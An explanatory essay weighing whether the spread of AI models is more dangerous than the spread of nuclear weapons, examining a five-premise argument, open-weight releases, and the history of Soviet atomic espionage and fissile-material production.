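# Is the spread of AI more dangerous than the spread of nuclear weapons?

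## What the comparison claims

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, metals that few states can produce, while a trained AI model is a computer file. Many people who compare the two technologies conclude that AI will spread more easily than the bomb did, and some also conclude that its spread is more dangerous. Such spread is usually called *proliferation*, which means that a dangerous capability passes to holders who did not have it before. A *holder* can be any state, company, group or person able to use the capability at will.

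Nuclear proliferation has a record of about eighty years. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, yet *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts only nine nuclear-armed countries. Advanced AI has no comparable record, which is one reason people who worry about it look to the nuclear record.

### Metal and files

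The scarce ingredient of a nuclear bomb is *fissile material*, which sustains the chain reaction that releases the bomb's energy. It can be either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope U-235, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, and raising that share, called *enrichment*, takes large industrial plants. Plutonium forms inside reactors and has to be extracted from the spent fuel. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that power reactors can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium extraction. A government that starts either one therefore gives outsiders a sign that it may be seeking a bomb.

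The AI models at issue here consist of very large sets of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers through a vast amount of calculation until the program that uses them can write software or answer chemistry questions. The finished numbers are called the *model weights*. Anyone who has the weights and a machine able to run them can use the model.

The calculation takes *compute*, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Developers need an enormous amount of it to train a model at the *frontier*, the most capable level that exists at a given date. Running a finished model for a single user takes far less. Klyman and Piliero therefore find one real similarity between bombs and models: both depend on finite physical inputs, so a developer cannot build an advanced model without advanced chips, just as a state cannot build a bomb without fissile material. The similarity applies to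 building a model but not to copying one.

The number of people who can copy a model depends on what its developer does with the weights. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights and offers only supervised access. Customers send in requests, and the developer can refuse a request or cut a customer off. These customers use the model but are not holders in the sense given above. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The alterations can include removing the safeguards, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and cheap. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they are published.

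A developer can also lose control of a model without meaning to. In February 2023 Meta allowed researchers to apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. *AI governance challenges part 3 proliferation*, a briefing from the think tank CFG, reports that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. It argues that such a release is irreversible because people can store copies offline on any number of devices and nobody can trace them all.

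### The argument in five premises

People usually take only a sentence or two to argue that the spread of AI is more dangerous than the spread of nuclear weapons, which leaves many of their assumptions unstated. The full argument is as follows.

1. Secrecy about a powerful technology fails within years.
2. The bomb still spread slowly, because it needs fissile material.
3. Copying an AI capability takes no such material.
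4. An AI capability will therefore reach more holders than the bomb did, and reach them sooner.
5. More holders mean more danger.

Therefore, the spread of AI is more dangerous than the spread of nuclear weapons.

Each premise has serious support. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, supports premise 1, since Soviet spies defeated its security. In 2022 Toby Ord concluded from this that even a developer with security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, should expect its key ideas to leak at a similar rate, with rival teams close behind (reported in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) draws almost the same contrast as premises 2 and 3, between knowledge that people can copy indefinitely and raw materials that are finite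 and concentrated in a few places. For premise 5, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the proliferation of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors as a growing risk that policy has not yet caught up with.

The reasoning from premise 1 to premise 4 works by elimination. If knowing how to build a bomb were enough to have one, dozens of states would have become nuclear powers after American secrecy failed. They did not, so something other than secrecy must have held them back. According to premise 2, it was the need for fissile material. AI has no equivalent material, according to premise 3, so nothing remains to slow its spread.

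There is reason to think that scarce fissile material was not the only obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes much of the restraint to politics. The United States offered security guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia who would forgo nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine already had Soviet weapons and their fissile material on their soil, so scarcity cannot explain why they gave them up in exchange for economic and security assistance. Similar bargains could perhaps restrain governments with AI, but they would do little about a private group, which has no alliance to protect and no aid to lose.

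Premise 3 is plainly true of weights that someone has published or stolen. But a rival who wants to match a closed model and cannot get its weights has to obtain the capability another way, and training a new model from scratch takes many chips. "An AI capability" in premise 3 therefore covers at least two situations, and the nuclear comparison partly holds in the second.

### Speed, reach and harm

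In the conclusion, "danger" covers three separate questions: how fast the capability spreads, how far it spreads, and how much harm each holder can do.

Speed is measured by the *lag*, the time between the first holder reaching a capability and a later holder matching it. Reach is how many holders there are in the end, and of what kind. A technology can spread quickly at first and still reach few holders. The second country to build the bomb did so four years after the first, but eight decades later only nine have it. Another technology could start slowly and end up everywhere. Speed matters because governments and companies can use the lag to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Reach matters because it determines who has to be deterred, persuaded or watched, and a few states with known capitals are easier to deal with than an unknown number of private groups.

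The danger of proliferation depends partly on how much harm each holder can do. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. The harm one holder of an AI model can do depends on the model, the holder's skill and resources, and how well others have defended themselves. Most of what people do with AI is harmless, so counting everyone who has a chatbot as a proliferation risk would make the comparison meaningless. The comparison makes sense only for a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into the systems that run a power grid or helping a novice produce a pathogen.

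Opinions on the size of the harm vary widely. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, makes one of the strongest claims: Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, quotes him as saying "There's never been a weapon as powerful." More cautiously, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that frontier developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack with AI's help as a credible concern. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from Stanford's centre for international security, compares the harm to nuclear winter, the uncertain cascade of failures after a nuclear war, rather than to a single all-or-nothing blow, arguing that AI does its damage by disrupting systems on which societies depend. If that is right, harm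 per holder may be hard to define, because the damage would add up from many small uses and no one holder would have caused it.

Separating the three questions shows a gap between premise 5 and the conclusion. Premise 5 is most plausible as a claim about one technology at a time, for example, that ten nuclear states are more dangerous than nine, or that a thousand holders of a dangerous model are more dangerous than a hundred. The conclusion compares two technologies, so the argument also needs an assumption about how the harm per holder compares between AI and nuclear weapons.

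A rough sum indicates how strong that assumption must be. Let *N* be the number of holders, *p* the chance that a typical holder causes a disaster in a given year, and *h* the harm that such a disaster does. The expected harm per year is then about

*N* × *p* × *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that nine thousand groups come to hold some dangerous AI capability, a thousand times the number of nuclear states. The yearly expected harm from AI then exceeds that from nuclear weapons only if *p* × *h* for the typical group is more than a thousandth of its value for the typical nuclear state. That could well be true. A nuclear disaster would do far more harm, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a small group with little to lose might be much readier to act. It could also be false, and the five premises aren't enough to tell which.

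The sum is also crude because it ignores how holders affect one another. Nuclear states deter each other, and a defender with a capable model can find and fix the weaknesses that an attacker with the same model would exploit. An additional holder may therefore raise or lower *p* for all the others.

### Who draws the comparison, and why others dispute it

Analysts have likened AI to at least fifty things, and nuclear weapons appear to have "won out", according to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. People use the comparison for quite different purposes. Some in Washington treat it as a precedent for winning a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

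Others see the nuclear age as a precedent for controlling AI. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, OpenAI head Sam Altman and UN secretary-general António Guterres have all cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a model. In September 2026, a candidate for secretary-general called for AI to be regulated much like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

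Some people use the comparison mainly to convey how large the risk from AI is. Leading AI scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Elon Musk has called the risk from AI "significantly higher" than that from nuclear weapons. Bill Gates told Vatican News in October 2026 that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and also more beneficial than nuclear energy. *比尔·盖茨最新专访* (冷眸, 2026), an account of that interview on the Chinese site Huxiu, makes clear that Gates was more concerned about cyberattacks and biological incidents in the next few years than about machines becoming self-aware.

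None of these uses depends on the five premises. The best statements of premise 3 come from critics of the analogy. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities, largely because developers in many firms and countries build AI and because little can stop a model from spreading once it is openly released. By their count, firms built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as reliably as fissile material, and that its strategic value accrues gradually. These critics conclude that nuclear-style controls will fail. In the five-premise argument, much the same facts support the conclusion that the spread of AI is more dangerous. Both conclusions could be true, but showing that AI is hard to contain does not by itself show that it is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

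Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wrote the fullest survey of the scholarly debate on this question. It covers 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendation. This selection favours scholars who found something useful in the analogy, so the count doesn't measure how many scholars accept it.

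The works make several different comparisons, which fall into four problem areas. One group studies the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists foresaw the bomb and tried to control it. These works disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace finds that the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success, while Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm by damaging deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. A second group deals with strategy between rival powers. These works generally hold that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology. A third group covers international institutions, and the IAEA is the model they propose most often and also the one they criticise most. The remaining works concern domestic safety rules and draw lessons from the regulation of nuclear power stations, which has very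 little to do with bombs.

The same differences recur across the four areas. AI is software, it advances very quickly, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would struggle to verify what anyone has. No event has united governments about AI's risks as Hiroshima did about the bomb's. Hatz also cites Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips much as governments control uranium. They say that releasing trained weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on the chips.

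Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, on the ground that scholars put it to three uses for which the technologies need not be closely alike.

- It supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which either side can destroy the other, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the infrastructure behind it.
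- It supplies warnings, and here a difference can be the very thing that teaches. If a control worked because uranium is a physical substance, scholars learn not to expect the same of software.
- It widens the range of proposals that people will take seriously. In 1946 the United States put to the United Nations the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but it makes an equally ambitious proposal for AI easier to discuss.

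This is a good defence of the analogy as an aid to thinking about policy, but it does not carry over to the five-premise argument. That argument ranks two dangers, so it depends on the nuclear record being evidence about what AI will do, and the differences between the two technologies weaken it directly. Hatz also notes, following Zaidi and Dafoe, that the nuclear age happened only once. On the nuclear side, then, Premise 1 generalises about powerful technologies from a single case of failed secrecy, in which the spies had an unusual amount of help.

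## How the American atomic secret was lost

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from how the Soviet Union caught up with the secretive Manhattan Project in four years. The "atomic secret" consisted of four kinds of knowledge: that a bomb was feasible, which scientific routes led to one, how to design the weapon, and how to run the factories that made its fissile material. The Soviet Union acquired these at different times, and not always from spies.

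### Whether a bomb was possible

The basic physics was never an American secret. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938 and published the result almost immediately. In March and April 1939 a French team published evidence that fission could sustain a chain reaction. Physicists in several countries then saw that a bomb might be possible, but they did not know whether it would take years or decades, or whether any government could afford it.

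Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes whether a bomb was feasible as one of the most important secrets, even though the answer is a single bit of information. A government that spends too little on a bomb project loses its money and gets no bomb, so it has reason to hold back while the price is uncertain. Once another country has succeeded, it knows that a large enough effort will produce a bomb.

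By the autumn of 1941, Moscow had a good estimate of the prospects for an atomic bomb. In July, the MAUD committee, a group of physicists advising the British government, had reported that a bomb could be built within a few years. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister with access to secret war files, passed a summary of the report to Soviet intelligence. Ord dates this to September. The historian David Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Both dates may be right, if September is when Cairncross handed the summary over.

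The Soviet leaders did nothing with the report. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected that the material was a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later directed the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year after it arrived. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought. Stalin had already ordered a small project, in September 1942, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. According to Ord, the project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

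The United States gave away its most valuable atomic secret, that a bomb would work, by using one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. No security officer could have prevented that. Two weeks later Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the Soviet state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. It is hard to say how much of Stalin's response was due to the information, because as well as removing Soviet leaders' doubt, Hiroshima gave them a stronger motive by convincing them that Washington would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement.

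### The routes, the design and the factories

Soviet physicists worked out part of the science themselves. In an unpublished paper written before the German invasion of June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need only kilograms of material. They did not think of plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet scientists learned only in March 1943, through espionage, that a reactor could run without enriched uranium and would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb.

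Ord names Klaus Fuchs as the likely source of the leak, but adds a question mark. Fuchs was a communist physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and joined the British bomb programme in 1941. A British source is plausible because, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Moscow spent a couple of years learning about the Manhattan Project mainly through Britain, which exchanged information with the Americans.

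Ord also lists the spy "Perseus", an unidentified physicist who supposedly passed on summaries of 237 secret American papers in the spring of 1943. The story comes from memoirs that Soviet intelligence officers published in the early 1990s. In *Project SOLO and Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) call the story disinformation, citing wartime Soviet cables that American codebreakers deciphered in the Venona programme and the US government released in 1995. Most historians now think that no such spy existed. The dispute is about who supplied the 1943 material and does not change the date when Kurchatov learned about plutonium.

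The Soviet Union received the bomb's design from two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs moved there in August 1944 with a British team. Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of the spies and their motives, reports that Soviet officials feared the FBI had planted false plans, and that the leaders of the Soviet bomb project had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed. Two matching sets of plans made a trick unlikely. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

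Two other spies supplied details of components. David Greenglass worked as a machinist at Los Alamos. George Koval, an American whom the Soviets had recruited while he lived in the Soviet Union, became a radiation officer in 1944 at Oak Ridge, the main enrichment site.

It is harder to date the leak of the design. Ord's table of leaks dates the first mention of implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb, to March 1945, Greenglass's information to September, and a very detailed description from Fuchs to October. But in Ord's list of spies, Hall handed over a detailed description in October 1944. Holloway mentions a Soviet document informing Beria, before the first American test in July 1945, that the device would use plutonium and roughly when it would be tested. Moscow seems most likely to have had the outline of the design before that test and the full description a few months after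 it.

Industrial methods were by far the largest part of the secret. In Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs, Oak Ridge accounted for 60 percent, the plutonium plant at Hanford for 20 percent and Los Alamos for only 4 percent. Hall and Fuchs both passed on information about enrichment methods, which appears in cables from April and May 1945. Russell McNutt, an engineer, supplied plant designs for Oak Ridge, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May supplied data on a Canadian reactor. In all, the spies sent about 10,000 pages of technical material. Even so, problems shut the first Soviet production reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

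| Part of the secret | First known or shown | Known in Moscow | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible on paper | July 1941 (MAUD report) | September or October 1941 | Cairncross |
| Feasible in practice | July 1945 (first test) | August 1945 | Hiroshima |
| Plutonium route | May 1940 in theory; early 1941 in the laboratory | March 1943 | Probably Fuchs |
| Design of the plutonium bomb | July 1945 (first test) | In outline before the test; in full by October 1945 | Hall, Fuchs, Greenglass |
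| Industrial methods | 1942 to 1945 | In part during 1945 | Spies and the Smyth Report |

### What Washington chose to publish

The Smyth Report was the US government's account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had asked the physicist Henry Smyth to write it. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The report explained how the project had enriched uranium, built reactors and made plutonium, but it left out implosion.

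Groves had a security reason for publishing so much. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the project and would soon go home, and journalists were already asking questions. With an official account, former employees would know what they could discuss and what could send them to prison. Groves also thought the valuable secrets were technical details, while critics thought a rival would gain more from the general outline. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who finds the critics "more right than wrong". A rival that knew which methods had worked could avoid those that had failed.

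Scholars disagree about how much the Soviet project gained from the Smyth Report. Ord considers it of relatively little use, because spies had already supplied most of the information. Gordin describes it as a checklist of problems and a primer for thousands of engineers. These views are more compatible than they seem. Kurchatov kept the stolen papers to himself and could not tell subordinates where the ideas came from, and many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. He could give the Smyth Report to everyone, even though much of its information was already in the stolen papers.

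Deleting a sentence from the Smyth Report also gave away a secret. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem in the Hanford reactors, and the editors cut that sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the cut and realized that the sentence was important. Early in the war, Soviet scientists had similarly noticed that the names of leading American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

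Good physicists could work out even what the Smyth Report left out. A reader's account in the Princeton Alumni Weekly describes a group at the University of Pennsylvania that had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb. They held seminars to work out the physics behind the report and submitted a book on it in 1946. Security concerns delayed publication until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop its discussion of implosion.

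### How much time the spies saved

Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building the bomb. Burr (2009), editor of a collection of declassified documents on the 1949 test, gives the same range. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and, Ord explains, rests mainly on when Soviet scientists learned about plutonium. They learned about it in March 1943, and Rhodes reasons that without spies they would have learned about it from the Smyth Report in August 1945.

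That gap is 29 months, but there are two reasons to doubt that closing it brought the bomb forward by nearly as much. Much of the early knowledge went unused at first, because the Soviet project had only about fifty people in 1943 and did not become a crash programme until after Hiroshima. British and German physicists had also worked out the plutonium route in theory by early 1941, and their Soviet colleagues might well have done the same. However, the estimate gives little weight to the stolen design, which must have saved some time after 1945.

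Holloway's figure is a little higher. He wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that spying saved two to three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts this as plausible but says it seems to be a subjective guess rather than the result of a model. Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked every stolen figure, which he thinks may have taken as long as doing the work from scratch, although it "surely saved much uncertainty".

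Gordin's view is hard to accept in full, because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. Kurchatov, who saw more of the material than any other Soviet scientist, wrote to a Communist Party official that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

There is a strong case that the Soviet Union would have succeeded anyway. It had excellent schools of physics and radiochemistry before the war, and its scientists could use the stolen material because they had already done much of the same work. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. According to Physics Today (1996), the first bomb of Soviet design exploded on 24 September 1951, which fits Holloway's estimate. But by then the designers had studied the American bomb and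 had plutonium from reactors that intelligence had helped them to build, so the date is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without spies.

Even on the highest of these estimates, perfect security would have delayed the Soviet bomb by only about three years. That could still have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950, and historians think he changed his mind partly because he had the bomb by then.

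### The test of August 1949

American analysts expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In October 1946 they forecast a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) told President Truman that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950 and that the most probable was mid-1953. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate over time.

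Steury says that this forecast last appeared on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. But Burr found a later paper, issued by a CIA office on 20 September, that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The paper came out three weeks after the explosion and three days before Truman announced it.

The analysts had based their estimate on how long the American project took. They did not account for the help the Soviet Union got from spies, captured German scientists and the Smyth Report, or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. They also relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and gave too little weight to better evidence. A source in an East German factory reported that the factory was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The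 only plausible use for that much calcium was in producing uranium metal. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947, so the test was two years behind the Soviet schedule.

The bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the Soviet government did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch debris from nuclear tests, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Further flights, rainwater secretly collected by the US Navy and British air samples also indicated a nuclear test.

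On 9 September CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave Truman a memorandum on "abnormal radio-active contamination" over the northern Pacific. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) notes that Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. American scientists then established that the bomb had used plutonium and dated the explosion to within a few days. On 23 September Truman announced that "an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R."

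The announcement shocked the Soviet leaders. They did not know that the United States could detect a test, and they had hoped to avoid provoking a larger American programme. The detection system had been operating routinely only since that spring. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that without it the test might have remained secret.

The important leaks to the Soviet Union took place between 1941 and 1945, several years before anyone in Washington knew that the secret was lost. The United States learned from the Soviet test in 1949 that its monopoly was over. Other governments learned from Truman's announcement that a country in ruins in 1945 could build a bomb in four years, but they learned nothing from it about how to do so. The extent of the loss became clear only in early 1950, when Fuchs confessed.

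### Secrecy tightens, then loosens

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by then more than three years old, restricted "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using it to generate power. As Harris (2021) explains in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the Act made no exception for work done outside the government, so officials could treat nuclear information as "born secret". A physicist with no connection to the weapons programme might have no right to publish a new idea.

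In early 1946, while Congress was working on the bill, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, another review of Wellerstein's book, says that the law's category of restricted data might never have existed without that leak. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, preferred to control nuclear materials rather than documents. Premise 2 implies that he was right about where control would work.

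After the Soviet test, officials worried most about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Truman decided to pursue it on 31 January 1950, within days of Fuchs's confession. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) recounts that Fuchs had attended a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 that reviewed the early work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the Manhattan Project, thought that the basic idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secrets, but he said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists from Wellerstein's book).

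The spy cases hardened attitudes further. Greenglass testified against his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius, and the government executed them both. It did not prosecute Hall because the evidence against him came from deciphered cables that it did not want to reveal.

The secret of the hydrogen bomb held much better. In 1952 Bethe argued that Fuchs's information would have misled Soviet physicists, since the American ideas of 1946 had turned out to be wrong. Edward Teller, the weapon's main advocate, feared that Fuchs had given away an idea central to the successful American design of 1951. Russian archives later showed that each was partly right. Soviet scientists spent years on the mistaken design and did not abandon it until early 1954. Holloway writes that Fuchs had also passed on the idea that worried Teller, but that scientists in neither country understood its use in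 the late 1940s.

Soviet scientists then found an equivalent design for a hydrogen bomb and tested it in November 1955, three years after the first American test of such a weapon. The atomic bomb, whose design had leaked, took the Soviet Union four years. The comparison is rough, because by the 1950s Soviet scientists had laboratories, reactors and experience that they had lacked in 1945, and American tests spurred them on. Still, it shows that a rival can catch up within years either because a secret leaks or because its own scientists solve the problem. Premise 1 doesn't distinguish between the two, and better security helps only against leaks.

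By the mid-1950s the American and Soviet governments were releasing nuclear science on purpose. In December 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in August 1955 at the first large international conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Kurchatov pressed for the Soviet delegation to present serious papers there. In April 1956 Kurchatov lectured in Britain on controlled fusion, which Western governments still kept secret.

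Officials justified such releases by separating "safe" knowledge about power and research from "dangerous" knowledge about weapons. Wilson writes that the boundary was never stable because much of the same science served both. According to the National Security Archive, one US Atomic Energy Commission official was already calling Atoms for Peace a "threat to peace" in 1955. Wartime spies had given a bomb design to one government, whereas the conference offered reactor science, but no bomb designs, to everyone who came.

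In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the main idea behind the hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopaedia articles. The US government sued to stop publication and then dropped the case. In the 1990s Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests and figures for stocks of weapons material, but weapon designs stayed secret.

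### Two months to two years

Ord estimates that an AI developer's key ideas would leak as fast as those of Los Alamos did, "roughly 2 months to 2 years" after each breakthrough. The wartime dates largely fit that range. Moscow had the MAUD report's findings two or three months after the committee wrote it, and the bomb's detailed design no more than about three months after the first test. News of plutonium took about two years to reach Moscow, counting from when American scientists isolated it in early 1941, or nearly three, counting from when they predicted its use in May 1940.

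But these intervals cover only ideas that leaked. Leaving out the ideas that never did makes secrecy look weaker than it was. Germany never obtained the MAUD report. Its scientists also wrongly rejected graphite as a reactor material and never discovered their mistake. British scientists had made the same mistake but learned of it from the Americans. Wellerstein judges that wartime security succeeded against the Axis powers and inquisitive members of Congress but failed against the Soviet Union, then an ally.

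The Soviet Union had advantages that few governments can count on when they spy. Communism attracted many educated people in Britain and the United States, including some of the scientists the project needed. The United States was also openly sending Moscow vast amounts of goods and industrial information under its Lend-Lease aid programme. Soviet officers called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the aid.

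Los Alamos was also less secure than it could have been. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the FBI and army intelligence shared the task of catching spies but disliked each other. Groves told Congress after the war that the project's security had been designed mainly to prevent careless talk rather than to find disloyal staff. Fewer than one employee in a thousand was a Soviet spy, but several of the spies held important posts.

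Ord grants some merit to the objection that the Soviet case was unusual, but still guesses that spying will remain very effective. That seems reasonable. Some AI researchers might leak secrets because they believe technology should be open, as Fuchs and Hall did because they believed in communism. Private companies also screen their staff less strictly than governments do, and their employees risk lighter penalties, so money may tempt more of them. The range of two months to two years is best read as the result of a capable state with willing helpers attacking imperfect security, and a developer who faces such a state should plan for that range.

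Ord's next step, that rival teams would then be "only just behind", has much weaker support. He treats having the ideas as almost the same as having the capability. Moscow had the MAUD findings in 1941 but no bomb until 1949, and its leaders ignored the findings for the first year. The argument by elimination from premise 1 to premise 4 has a related problem, because it assumes that the failure of American secrecy left dozens of states knowing how to build a bomb. The spies had given the design to only one. Other governments could learn from Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and, later, the Geneva papers that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make the material for it.

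Britain is the best evidence that knowledge was not enough to build a bomb quickly. It started serious work before the United States did, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos, but it did not test its first bomb until 1952, seven years after the Americans and three years after the Soviet Union.

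## Why fissile material slowed the spread of the bomb

After the war Britain still had to build its own reactors to make plutonium for a bomb. Premise 2, that the bomb spread slowly because it needs fissile material, is a generalisation from cases like this. The evidence for it is strong for the first two decades of the nuclear age but much weaker from the 1970s on, when enrichment had become far cheaper but new nuclear states appeared less often than before.

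### From ore to bomb material

Natural uranium contains more than a hundred times as much U-238 as U-235, and U-238 cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. The two forms of uranium are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight, and U-238 is little more than one percent heavier. Each pass raises the share of U-235 only slightly, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. According to Ord, the work looked so vast in the early days that many scientists were unsure whether a bomb was worth pursuing.

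Plutonium avoids this problem. In a reactor, some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, a different element, so chemists can separate it from the uranium. This is cheaper than enrichment but still takes heavy industry. A graphite reactor of the 1940s needed about 50 tonnes of uranium and graphite much purer than factories normally made. The used fuel was so radioactive that the Americans had to design a plant that workers could run by remote control, watching through an early form of closed-circuit television.

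A unit that nuclear inspectors use gives a sense of the quantities. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material from which inspectors cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Since natural uranium is 0.7 percent U-235, the least natural uranium that contains this much is

25 kg ÷ 0.007 ≈ 3,570 kg,

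or about three and a half tonnes. That assumes the plant recovers every atom of U-235, which no plant does. The IAEA itself counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, and the wartime American programme used about 10 tonnes for each uranium bomb. These are planning figures. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum for a weapon, and notes that the US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's.

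Ten tonnes of uranium metal would fill about half a cubic metre, and one lorry could carry it. The difficult part is the plant needed to extract about 25 kg of U-235 from it.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made fissile material. In Ord's breakdown, they took about 80 percent and Los Alamos took 4 percent. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, with 63 percent going to Oak Ridge and 21 percent to Hanford. Their combined share is slightly higher than in Ord's breakdown because the Brookings total leaves out the cost of adapting the bombers and training their crews.

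Wellerstein (2013) reports in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that nearly three-quarters of the money went on building the plants rather than running them, and concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the project had needed its scientists but that they could not have produced the bomb without industry. Wellerstein's main example is Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but whose programme never came close to industrial production.

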